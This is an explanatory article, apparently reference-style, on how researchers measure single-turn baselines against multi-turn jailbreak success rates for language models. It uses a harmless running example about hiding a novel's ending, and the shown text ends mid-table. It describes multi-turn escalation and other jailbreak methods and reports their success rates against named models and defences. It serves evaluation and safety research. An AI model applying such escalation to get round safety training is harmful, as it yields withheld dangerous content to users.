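# Single-Turn Baselines for Multi-Turn Harms in Language Models

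## Conversations, attacks and success rates

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does. With large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, it mostly means trying to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to withhold, such as instructions for a weapon or a campaign of harassment against a named person. An attempt that gets past the training is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks fit into one message, while others take a whole conversation, in which the user starts with something harmless or mild and moves step by step towards the harmful outcome. This pattern is usually called multi-turn escalation.

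Testers often report that a model refuses a request in a single message but complies over a longer conversation. They usually give two success rates, a low one for the single message, which serves as the baseline, and a higher one for the conversation. Whether the gap between them measures the effect of conversation on the model's defences depends on how the testers got each number.

### The parts of a test

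Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming traditionally gave developers qualitative information about what could go wrong, but is increasingly used to score models and attacks against each other. Producing a score requires a goal, a target, an attacker, a judge and a rule for combining the judge's verdicts.

The goal is the harmful outcome the tester tries to obtain, usually written as one request in a test set. The target is the model and its settings, including the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Because of this randomness, the model can refuse a message one time and answer the same message the next.

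The attacker sends the messages. It may be a person at a keyboard, a fixed script, or a second language model that reads each reply before writing the next message. Every attacker has a budget, a limit on the number of messages, restarts or other resources it can spend. One user message and the model's reply to it make a turn. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks under fixed conditions, write turn *t* as

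rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where M is the model, qₜ the user's message, rₜ the reply, and Hₜ₋₁ the history, meaning every message and reply that came before. At the first turn the history is empty. Formally that is the whole difference between a single message and a conversation: from the second turn on, the model's input includes its own earlier replies.

The judge decides whether a reply counts as harmful. Depending on the study, the judge may be a person, a keyword-matching program or another language model. Some judges read only the last reply, while others read the whole conversation. Many automated attacks also send the judge's scores back to the attacker, which uses them to decide whether to continue or start again.

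Judges make mistakes, which bias the measured success rate. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average equal the judge's true positive rate times α, plus its false positive rate times (1 − α). In their example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false positives than misses on the first system and more misses than false positives on the second. A judge's errors could also differ between single replies and five-turn transcripts, which are longer and harder to read, so using the same judge for both does not by itself make their success rates comparable.

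### One goal, two records

As a harmless example, suppose a publisher has trained an assistant never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a tester checks how well the training works by trying to get the murderer's name. For the plain request, the tester opens a new conversation and asks for the name in one message, without using any tricks. The assistant declines. The tester's log holds the message, the reply, the settings and a verdict that the attempt failed.

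On the second run, the tester asks first about the house where the story takes place, then about the people staying in it, where everyone was on the night of the murder, and whose account doesn't hold up. In the fifth message, the tester asks who that leaves, and the assistant names the murderer. The log contains five messages and five replies, but the conversation counts as one success, as a single reply would have, because the tester wanted one name.

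Even here, the tester makes choices that a percentage alone doesn't show. If the assistant reveals the name at turn four and declines at turn five, a judge that reads every reply counts the attack as a success, but one that reads only the last reply counts it as a failure. If the tester's software deletes a refused message and tries another wording, the finished transcript may show five turns even though the assistant answered eight messages.

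Suppose the tester repeats this with 100 novels, and the plain request gets the name for 8 of them while the conversation gets it for 40. The attack success rates (ASRs) are then 8% and 40%. The lift, which is the multi-turn rate minus the baseline rate on the same goals, is 32 percentage points. If the tester had divided by messages instead of conversations, 40 successful replies out of 500 would also have been 8%, and the escalation would have appeared to have no effect.

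ASR normally measures the share of goals achieved. Zhang and colleagues define it as the percentage of harmful behaviours for which the judge accepts a response as meeting the objective. They calculate it over 159 behaviours from HarmBench, a public test set used in many of these studies. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks. Because ASR counts goals, a tester can raise it by allowing more attempts at each goal and counting any success, without improving the attack.

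Chouldechova and colleagues propose specifying what an ASR is supposed to estimate, a quantity statisticians call the estimand. It depends on three things: the population of goals that the test set represents, the conditions under which the attacker works, and the definition of success. If any of these differs between two ASRs, they estimate different quantities, even if they share a label. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to a drug trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. That comparison would be invalid however large the sample. They argue that such mismatches are common in red teaming.

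In the novels example, the success rate for the plain request is an estimate of how often the assistant gives away an ending when someone asks once, outright. The rate for the conversation is an estimate of how often it does so when someone leads up to the request over five messages in a particular way. Both rates are worth knowing, but the difference between them is the combined effect of everything that differed between the two runs, which may include much more than the escalation.

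### How the comparison became standard

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), published in August 2024, did much to draw attention to the contrast between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Developers of model defences were then reporting single-digit success rates for automated attacks, nearly all of which used a single message. Li, Han and colleagues had experienced human red teamers attack four of these defences through multi-turn conversations and reported success rates above 70%.

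The team, mostly from the company Scale AI, took 240 goals from HarmBench. Up to three red teamers tried each goal against each defence through a chat window. Each had at most 30 minutes and could not see the others' attempts. Human reviewers checked the claimed successes, and the model GPT-4o then made a final check that could remove successes but not add any. For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks on three of the defences and counted a goal as achieved if any of the six succeeded. For the fourth defence, the closed-source Cygnet, they used the automated results from its developers' paper.

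| Defence | Human multi-turn ASR | Automated single-turn attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0.0% (developers' figure) |

The headline slightly simplifies these results. Human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of goals against three of the four defences. Against one of those three, DERTA, the automated attacks combined succeeded on 68.3% of goals, and even the weakest succeeded on 16.2% alone. Humans did better against all four defences, by a very large margin on RR and LAT.

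The table does not show how much of the margin came from conversation, because the number of turns, the attacker and the effort all change between the right-hand column and the middle one. The attacks in the right-hand column came from programs running on default settings for a set number of steps. Those in the middle column came from people, most of whom had already red-teamed several frontier models, and a goal could get up to an hour and a half of their time. If the same people had been given the same half hour but only one message per fresh conversation, they might have done nearly as well, or they might have got nowhere.

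Some smaller differences favored the automated attacks and others favored the humans. Two of the automated attacks had access to the model's internal workings, which the humans lacked. The humans could switch between three temperature settings. Li and colleagues list most of these differences and warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks.

They also report that 91.62% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. This is good evidence of how skilled attackers like to work when nobody limits them, but it doesn't show that they needed the extra turns, because nobody asked them to try with only one. The team suggests restricting red teamers to a single turn as a follow-up. The table also gives no success rate for the plain request, which matters because the red teamers classified some of their successes against each of the four defences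 as simply asking.

The team published the successful conversations as a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, with 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, an average of just over five each. They removed the models' replies and some of the most sensitive material. Because the dataset contains only successful attacks, it can't be used to calculate how often attacks succeeded against the original defences, but it gave other researchers real multi-turn attacks to study.

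Two years later, developers and security companies routinely run both kinds of test, but they do not always count the same things. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. They report single-turn ASR as a share of prompts and multi-turn ASR as a share of attacks, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation. Neither rate is therefore a share of goals. In a blog post about the work, Cisco describes the multi-turn rates from an earlier study as 2 to 10 times higher than "single-turn baselines", which is how the phrase is now used.

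Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document released with the model in September 2026, takes another approach. The single-turn score is the share of prompts for which the model's reply did not help with the harm. For the multi-turn score, policy experts write a persona, objectives and tactics for an imaginary user, and a second Claude model plays that user. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Each risk area has its own grading rubric. Because the two scores use different test material and different units, subtracting one from the other would not give a lift.

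### The dispute

Some researchers see a baseline as a control group, without which a multi-turn success rate cannot show whether escalation had any effect. A model that gave up the murderer's name at turn five might have given it up at turn one, or on the third try at a single-turn request. The judge might also have scored conversations more leniently than single replies. Zhang and colleagues object that because attacks are tested under different budgets, judges and retry rules, it is often unclear whether a reported gain reflects a stronger attack or different experimental conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues go further, arguing that anyone who scores a new attack by its best result over many tries should show that it beats sending the plain request as many times.

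The opposing view is that a single prompt tests something else, so a model's refusal of it is weak evidence about conversations and a poor baseline for them. Conley and Chang call the two kinds of evaluation "overlapping but distinct". They argue that real attackers rephrase after a refusal, break a task into pieces and escalate gradually, and that a test that allows none of this leaves out the conditions in which attackers operate. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) makes a similar case from incidents in which chatbots reportedly did harm over weeks or months of contact, and concludes that single-turn benchmarks may systematically underestimate such failures. For the publisher in the example, the ending has leaked even if a reader needed five turns to learn it. The assistant's response to a blunter request is of some interest, but it doesn't measure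 how often endings leak.

The two camps often use the same chart to estimate different things. The first wants to know the effect of escalation, which requires measuring two conditions in the same way and comparing them. The second wants to know the rate of harm in the kind of conversation people really have, for which a realistic sample of conversations matters more than a control. In practice, they disagree about what a tester should use as the single-turn baseline. The term can mean the goal asked plainly, a clever attack squeezed into one message, or several other things, and each would change the size of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn results.

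Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) study how AI assistants respond to users in distress. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, they write that risk can build up over a conversation in a way that a single message cannot show. They also criticize earlier studies in their field for never isolating the effect of spreading the same cues across an otherwise identical conversation.

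## Six tests called a single-turn baseline

Researchers use the phrase "single-turn baseline" for at least six tests. In all of them, the model reads a single message with no conversation history. The tests differ in what that message contains and how many times the tester may send it.

### What goes into the message

The simplest is the plain request, the goal sent once with no attack technique. The share of goals that the model then fulfils is the plain compliance rate, which Chouldechova and colleagues write as

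ASR_base = (1/n) Σ J(Rᵢ; Pᵢ)

where n is the number of goals, Pᵢ the request for goal i, Rᵢ the model's single reply, and J the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is roughly the success rate of someone with no skill and no patience.

A repeated-request baseline sends the plain request K times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counts the goal as achieved if any reply succeeds. K should match the attack's budget. If the attacker may draw 20 replies for each goal, the tester sends the plain request 20 times. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend running this test alongside the single attempt, with the same settings as the attack, to show how much of the gain comes from extra tries and how much comes with changing the prompt. A tester can't calculate the repeated rate from the plain compliance rate. With a plain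 rate of 8%, ten tries will achieve about 57% of the goals if every goal has an 8% chance on each independent try, but only 8% if the model always fulfils the same 8 goals in 100 and never the others.

A single-prompt attack also fits into one message, but the message uses a technique for getting past the model's training. Chouldechova and colleagues define an attack as a transformation τ that turns the request P into a new prompt τ(P). The plain request is the special case in which τ changes nothing. Attacks vary in strength, so the baseline result depends on which one the tester picked. A single prompt can even succeed more often than a conversation. Conley and Chang use attack techniques in their single prompts and report single-turn rates for three Amazon Nova models that are 26 to 35 percentage points above the multi-turn rates.

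The other three baselines are built from an existing conversation. The one-message version puts the whole conversation into a single user message. This changes more than the number of turns, because the model's earlier replies either appear as text from the user instead of its own words or, if the tester leaves them out, are missing from the context the model had at the last turn.

For the last-message control, the tester sends only the final user message, in a new conversation. A low success rate can be misleading, because final messages often depend on earlier ones for their meaning, and a model can't help with a request that is unclear without them. Harmless requests can depend on earlier messages too. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) compared answers to the final message with and without the history in 180 conversations from outside safety testing, and estimated that they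 differed materially in 44.7% of cases.

The first-reply baseline requires no extra run, because the tester looks up the judge's verdict on the first reply in a conversation that has already been scored. What it measures depends on the opening message. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, that message is the harmful request itself, so the first reply answers a plain request. If an escalation opens with a harmless question, a near-zero rate of harmful first replies mostly reflects that opening.

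| Baseline | Held fixed | What varies | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Goal, model, judge | Wording, technique, turns, number of tries | How often does the model fulfil the goal when someone asks once, outright? |
| Repeated-request baseline | Goal, model, judge, number of tries | Wording, technique, turns | Does the attack achieve more than asking again and again? |
| Single-prompt attack | Goal, model, judge, use of some technique | Which technique, turns | Does the multi-turn attack achieve more than a particular attack that fits into one message? |
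| One-message version | Content of the conversation, model, judge | Division into turns, status of the model's earlier replies | Does it matter that the content arrives in separate turns? |
| Last-message control | Final user message, model, judge | Presence of the history | Does the harmful reply depend on what came before? |
| First-reply baseline | Conversation, model, judge | Position of the reply, and the message it answers | Is the first reply already harmful, or does the harm come later? |

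The "held fixed" column lists what a well-run test keeps constant. If the goals or the judge also differ, the comparison can't be used to answer the question in the last column.

A study can include several of these tests. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, gave three small open models the goal alone, the current message without its history, and the whole conversation in one message. They also placed the goal after a series of harmless filler turns, which separates the effect of the history's length from the effect of its content. Their results describe the models' internal activity, not success rates.

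### One conversation, six results

In the earlier example, the publisher's assistant named the murderer during a five-message conversation. The six baselines might give the following results for the same novel. When the tester asks outright, the assistant refuses. When the tester asks outright ten times, it refuses nine times and gives the name once. It also refuses when the tester sends a single message with a trick in it. When the tester puts all five questions in one message, the assistant answers them all and names the murderer. When the tester sends only the final question, "Who does that leave?", the assistant asks for more detail. The sixth baseline is the first reply in the original conversation, which described the house and would be acceptable to any publisher.

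One novel can only give a success or a failure on each test. Over the tester's 100 novels, of which the conversation gives away 40, the results could look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Baseline | Endings revealed | Lift of the conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8% | +32 points | 5 |
| Repeated request, ten tries | 20% | +20 points | 2 |
| Single-prompt attack | 32% | +8 points | 1.25 |
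| One-message version | 50% | −10 points | 0.8 |
| Last-message control | 0% | +40 points | undefined |
| First-reply baseline | 1% | +39 points | 40 |

The claim "Multi-turn attacks are five times as effective" is correct in the first row and wrong in the other five, although all six rows use the same 100 conversations. The claim has no definite meaning until the tester names the baseline. Reporting the lift in percentage points doesn't solve this, because the lift ranges from −10 to +40 depending on the baseline.

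A published example comes very close to this sentence. The earlier Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), tested eight open-weight models. The average success rate was 13.11% for single-turn attacks and 64.21% for multi-turn attacks, a ratio of 4.9. Ratios for individual models range from 1.7 to 8.5, a little below Cisco's headline range of 2 to 10.

The baseline was a set of 1,024 prompts that the team sampled from a proprietary database and grouped by threat and attack technique. The conversations pursued 96 separately defined harmful intents, so this is a single-prompt attack baseline whose goals differ from those of the conversations. "Five times" therefore means that the conversations succeeded at about five times the rate of single prompts with other aims. These models may well be much weaker in conversation, but the ratio doesn't measure how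 much weaker, because the team didn't report how often the models fulfilled the 96 intents in response to a single message.

Ratios also become unstable when the baseline is low. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) compared a plain request with a simulated conversation on 132 malicious scenarios. Qwen3-4B's harm scores were 0.76% and 42.42%, a ratio of 56. The 0.76% represents one scenario, so a second harmful reply to a plain request would have halved the ratio. GPT-5-mini scored zero on the plain requests and 14.39% in conversation, so its ratio is undefined. Llama-3.1-8B, with scores of 9.85% and 86.36%, has the smallest defined ratio in these results but by far the largest lift.

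### Placing published comparisons

A sentence or two in a paper's description of its methods is often enough to identify the baseline:

- Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, used single-prompt attacks, which a language model generated for the same harmful intents as the conversations.
- *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) used one-message versions, with each attack in both a single-prompt and a multi-turn format.
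- Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, used a last-message control, sending a payment agent only the final message of each recorded attack.
- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used a first-reply baseline, continuing each conversation for three more exchanges after the model's stored first answer.

The first three works on this list all call their baselines "single-turn", but one baseline is an attack generator, one is a text format and one is a fragment of a conversation. Plotting their single-turn rates on one chart would therefore compare three different things.

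### The wording of a plain request

Even for the plain request, the tester has to choose a wording, and results tables seldom report that choice. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, put 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B-IT at three levels of explicitness. The model answered 52.6% of them when the wording was indirect, 11.0% when it was direct and 1.9% when it was blunt.

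Karne had language models and human annotators check that the three versions asked for the same thing, and graded the answers against the original request. Most of the answers that the model gave only to softer wordings were harmful by that standard, which suggests that the indirect requests weren't simply milder ones that the model was right to answer. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one of eight replies complied, so the chance of an answer on a single try will generally be lower than the reported percentages.

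The wording of the single-turn requests can change the lift greatly, because blunt requests give a low baseline that makes a multi-turn attack look more powerful. Suppose a multi-turn attack, also with eight tries per goal, achieved 60% of these 647 goals. Compared with the blunt requests, it would have a lift of 58 points and look 32 times as effective. Compared with the direct ones, the lift would be 49 points and the ratio 5.5. Compared with the indirect ones, the lift would be 7 points, which would make it hard to claim that long conversations are especially dangerous.

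A tester can end up with a blunt baseline without trying to exaggerate anything. Test sets often also use the goal to tell the judge what to look for, which works best when the wording is as explicit as possible. When Karne tested requests from three public test sets, including HarmBench, in their original wording, the model answered 9.3% of them, a rate between those for the direct and blunt versions. Escalating conversations tend to be less explicit, at least in their early turns. Comparing one with a blunt request therefore changes both the wording and the number of turns, and the lift includes both effects. To isolate the effect of the turns, the tester would have to word the plain request about as explicitly as the conversation.

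It is debatable whether an indirect request still counts as plain. Conley and Chang include "Soft Paraphrase" among their single-turn attack procedures, which suggests that they would class at least some rewording as an attack. But people with bad intentions have little reason to announce them, so a request that does so bluntly may be the more artificial test. Where to draw the line is partly a matter of convention. A tester can publish the plain compliance rate at more than one level of explicitness, so that readers can see whether the lift persists when the wording changes.

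## What it shows when a model simply answers

In the running example, the judge counted 8 endings out of 100 as revealed in response to the plain request. Some or all of these may not be training failures. An ending may be no secret, because the back cover gives it away. The judge may have misread a reply that named the man who found the body. Or the assistant may have listed every guest in the house, which includes the murderer's name without identifying him or her as the murderer.

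When a model appears to fulfil a plain request in a test meant to use real harmful goals, the goal may not be harmful, the judge may be wrong, the answer may be empty, or the model may have answered when it should have refused. All four raise the measured rate of compliance with plain requests, but only the last is a weakness in the model. A tester can check for each of them.

### Requests that break no rule

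A tester can check whether a goal is harmful without running a model, by reading the rule it is supposed to break and asking whether a full answer would break that rule. Chouldechova and colleagues did this for part of a set of 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreak methods. The set has ten requests in each of 16 categories, which Chu's team took from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

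Without any attack, the models in that comparison fulfilled between 31% (Llama 2 7B Chat) and 52% (Vicuna 7B) of the requests, and 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless. In the adult content category, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how to use adult dating apps and how adult websites charge for subscriptions, which a model could answer without violating the policies under any reasonable reading.

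They then went through all ten requests under "political activities". Chu's team had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. The OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time prohibited campaigning and lobbying, including producing campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. A full answer would clearly break that policy for one request, arguably break it for seven, and clearly not break it for two. Much of the trouble was in the wording, because most of the requests ask whether the model *can* do something, and a truthful "yes" does no harm.

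Chu's team also published sample replies from Llama 3 to ten requests. The model refused only the one that clearly broke the policy, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. A tester who counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would report a 90% success rate, even though the model refused the only request it clearly should have.

Llama 3 responded to three of the ten requests by asking for details, such as which issues the campaign wanted to raise. In a multi-turn test, if the user then supplies the details and the model writes the material, the goal will count as a failure in one turn and a success in two. This could be mistaken for escalation, even though the original request was just incomplete and a fuller single message might have had the same result.

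### Wrong verdicts and empty answers

Even when the goal is valid, the plain compliance rate depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Vicuna 7B and scored the replies in three ways. A keyword matcher, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a rate of 30%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 4%. A language model following the instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring method, gave 24%. A tester excluding the goals that Vicuna answers plainly would drop 15 of the 50 using the keyword matcher, 2 using the classifier and 12 using the language model.

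Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong. To find out, people have to read a sample of the replies, ideally without seeing the judges' verdicts, and work out how often each judge flags harmless replies and how often it misses harmful ones. They should do this separately for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often misclassified a safe habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

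The sample also has to include replies to plain requests. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry consortium, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then under a range of single-prompt attacks. Their judge classified 11.08% of the plain replies and 18.65% of the replies under attack as harmful. When the team checked the judge against human labels on replies to attacks, it flagged 37.9% of the safe replies as harmful. At that error rate, it would flag 37.9% of replies on average even if every reply were safe. Both measured rates are far lower, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe replies in the main test, and readers can't use the error rates from the check to correct the 11.08%.

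A keyword matcher can correctly find no refusal phrase in a reply that is still empty, so the missing phrase alone doesn't make the reply a success. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 plain requests. Every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, so the keyword success rate was 100%. The StrongREJECT judge found a success for only half of the requests, and an informal manual check found one for about 42%. Some of the replies without refusal phrases were incoherent text containing words from the request.

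Scoring the content of an answer separately from its willingness filters out most replies of this kind. The StrongREJECT score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 if it isn't, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success. The two ratings must therefore add up to at least 7, and a vague answer fails however willing it sounds.

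Tests differ in what they count as a violation. Maple and colleagues rate most replies on whether they treat the harmful act as acceptable and on whether they give usable help, and the top rating on either makes a reply a violation. A reply that complies but contains only common knowledge can therefore count as one. That is reasonable if the harm lies in a model's approval of violence, but less so if it lies in the instructions.

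### Requests a model should have refused

If the goal is harmful, the verdict is right and the answer has real content, the model lacks a refusal it should have. The most thorough recent search for such gaps is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI. In July 2026, it tested the flagship models of four developers: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

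The team used 360 goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half came from Propensity, a set of requests with an obvious harmful purpose. The other half came from DeepHarm, a set of technical requests that state no purpose but whose answers have little legitimate use. Two outside specialists rated each DeepHarm goal on whether it made technical sense, whether the potential harm went beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. A request for a gun to shoot a crowd would not qualify, because without the stated purpose it becomes an ordinary question about getting a gun. The team revised goals that did not meet these criteria.

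For the repeated-request baseline (K = 10), the team sent each request ten times with no attack, to imitate someone who keeps repeating a question until the model answers. A goal counted as fulfilled if at least one of the ten replies passed three automated evaluators. One rated how fully the reply complied, another how relevant it was to the goal, and the third how much of the team's list of harmful information for that goal it covered.

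| DeepHarm goals fulfilled (of 36 per domain) | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber | All 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four models fulfilled any of the 180 Propensity goals. Across all 360 goals, the plain compliance rates were 0% for Claude Fable 5, 0.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 4.2% for Grok 4.5. All 17 successes were on requests that stated no harmful purpose. That fits Karne's finding that models answer blunt requests less often, although the two sets of goals differ in content as well as wording.

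Grok's 15 answers look like real gaps. The team also asked each model to label all 360 goals as harmful or harmless, and counted a blocked or refused attempt as "harmful". All but one of Grok's labels were "harmful", so it fulfilled at least 14 goals that it did not label harmless. The specialists agreed least about the chemical and explosives goals, but only 5 of the 17 successes fall in those two domains.

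The evaluators probably didn't inflate the counts either. On 600 human-labelled replies to jailbreak attempts, they counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. At that false positive rate, over 60 of Gemini's roughly 2,900 replies in the baseline test would have passed by mistake, but its total was one goal, so plain refusals must be easier to judge than replies to attacks. Misses are the bigger worry, because a model that complied in one of ten runs would have had roughly a one in four chance of going unnoticed.

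Many of the zeros came from filters that blocked a request before the model could reply. For Claude Fable 5, the filter blocked every run of every request. The other three varied by domain (each cell gives the share of runs blocked for DeepHarm, then for Propensity):

| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 2.8% / 0% | 2.8% / 0% | 38.9% / 38.9% |
| Biological | 80.6% / 100% | 97.2% / 100% | 80.6% / 83.3% |
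| Radiological and nuclear | 19.9% / 2.8% | 0% / 0% | 2.8% / 8.3% |
| Explosives | 5.6% / 11.1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Cyber | 80.6% / 94.4% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The zero for Claude Fable 5 describes the filtered service that customers and attackers use. It doesn't show how the model behind the filter would have replied. If a long conversation later achieved one of these goals, the tester would know that it had got past the filter, but not whether it had made the model itself less likely to refuse. Gemini's zeros outside biology are easier to interpret because the model itself replied to nearly every request there.

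A baseline near zero also makes later attack results easier to interpret. Timm and colleagues then tested 1,500 attacks, each a single message with or without a scripted follow-up. They called an attack universal if it achieved at least 75% of the goals in a domain, or 54 of 72. Gemini had fulfilled only one explosives goal when asked plainly, so if an attack achieved 54, at least 53 must be new, meaning that ten plain requests had failed to achieve them. Grok had fulfilled seven goals in its weakest domain, so at least 47 of the 54 must be new there. By contrast, an attack on Vicuna that achieved 60% of Chu's 160 requests would have 96 successes, but as few as 13 might be new, because Vicuna complied with 52% of the requests when asked plainly.

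### Whether a plain answer disqualifies a goal

Some testers conclude that goals a model answers plainly have no place in a test of escalation. Their argument has three premises:

1. Escalation has had an effect on a goal only if the conversation obtained something that the model would have withheld from a plain request.
2. The model fulfils this goal when it receives the plain request.
3. The conversation obtained nothing more harmful than the plain answer.

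It follows that the success of the conversation on this goal is no evidence of escalation.

The reasoning is valid, but the second and third premises are harder to establish than they look. Because replies are random, "fulfils this goal" can mean every time or one time in ten. If a model answers one plain request in ten but gives way in every conversation, the conversation has a large effect, which a tester who saw only the one plain answer would wrongly dismiss. Conversely, a model that answers a plain request three times in ten will refuse a single try 70% of the time, so a tester can easily conclude that it always refuses. It will refuse ten tries in a row only about 3% of the time, so repeating the plain request before sorting goals into groups makes this mistake much less likely.

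The third premise fails if the plain answer is a rough outline and the conversation yields full instructions. A yes-or-no judge would count both as successes, but a graded score for each reply would show the difference.

People can accept all this and still want to keep these goals, partly because compliance with a plain request is itself a safety finding. It is arguably a worse one than a failure at turn five, since anyone can send a plain request, while a successful escalation takes some patience and skill. A report that gave only Grok's results under attack would omit the 15 goals that needed no attack. How much this matters depends on the test set, because explaining how dating apps work, for example, is not a weakness.

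Another objection is that refusing a plain request is weak evidence of safety, so excluding the goals a model fulfills when asked plainly does not leave only goals it protects well. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro look equally safe on the baseline alone, since each fulfilled one goal in 360 when asked plainly. But of the 1,500 attacks, 249 were universal in at least one domain against Gemini, and none were against GPT-5.6 Sol.

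Maple and colleagues found a similar pattern across types of harm. Violent crime had the lowest plain rate, 1.56% (3 replies out of 192), which rose to 16.67% under attack. Sexual content had the highest plain rate, 20.31%, which fell to 17.67% under attack. They suggest that attacks work by getting around refusals, so attacks have the most room to raise the rate for harms that models refuse most often. This also lends some support to the other side, because if escalation works on refusals too, its effect is best tested on goals that a model refuses when asked plainly.

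### Keeping, dropping or separating the goals

The remaining objection is that dropping goals can make a weak model look better than a strong one. Suppose two assistants are meant to keep the same 100 endings secret. Assistant A reveals 60 when asked plainly and 70 in conversation, including those 60. Assistant B reveals 5 when asked plainly and 40 in conversation, including those 5.

| Policy | Assistant A | Assistant B |
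|---|---|---|
| Keep all goals | 70% | 40% |
| Drop goals answered plainly | 25% (10 of 40) | 37% (35 of 95) |
| Report both groups | 60 answered plainly; 25% of the other 40 | 5 answered plainly; 37% of the other 95 |

Keeping all the goals shows the share of endings that leak in conversation, which is probably what the publisher cares about most. It also makes the conversation look most effective against Assistant A, even though it revealed only 10 more endings there than a plain request would have.

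Dropping the plainly answered goals corrects that and reverses the ranking, so Assistant A now appears safer although it leaks nearly twice as many endings. The two percentages also cover different sets of novels, because A's includes only the 40 endings that it guards best. A tester could score both assistants on the same goals by dropping every goal that either one answers plainly. But then each assistant's score would depend on which others were in the test, and adding one very weak assistant could remove most of the goals for all of them.

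Reporting both groups avoids the reversal, and readers can work out the other two rates if the report also gives the conversation's result on the plainly answered goals. That result may be below 100%. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave harmful replies less often under attack than when asked plainly. The model may have failed to interpret the disguised request, the judge may have failed to interpret the reply, or the model may have detected an attack and refused. These were single-prompt attacks, but a suspicious series of questions could also trigger refusals. Dropping the plainly answered goals would hide this effect, because an attack can do worse than the plain request only on those goals. The drawback of reporting both groups is that one may be too small for a percentage to mean much, as with Assistant B's 5 plainly answered goals.

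A tester can also select goals before the main test. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 candidate requests on 12 systems, kept those that at least two systems had answered unsafely, and ranked them by how many systems had responded safely. Two people then chose 24 requests from the top 75 for each type of harm. This method favours requests that can produce a harmful answer but that most systems handle well, and every model gets the same list. Because the requests were selected this way, the 11.08% plain rate doesn't estimate the rate for harmful requests in general.

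None of the three policies deals with harmless requests properly. A question about dating apps, for example, inflates the overall rate if the tester keeps it and the plainly answered group if the tester reports both. If the tester drops it only because a model answered it, it stays in the test for any model that refused. Testers should use the written policy to remove harmless requests for every model before seeing any replies. A tester who looks for harmless goals only among those a model has answered will tend to find them there, and removing them will make weak models look better than they are, as dropping every plainly answered goal does.

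## How the baseline changes the reading of a success rate

Suppose a tester keeps every goal in the test set and ends up with a plain compliance rate, s, and a multi-turn success rate, m. There are at least four ways to summarize the result, and they can give very different impressions of the same model. In this invented example, a tester has tried 100 goals as plain requests and again through multi-turn escalation:

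| | Succeeds in conversation | Fails in conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds when asked plainly | 25 | 5 | 30 |
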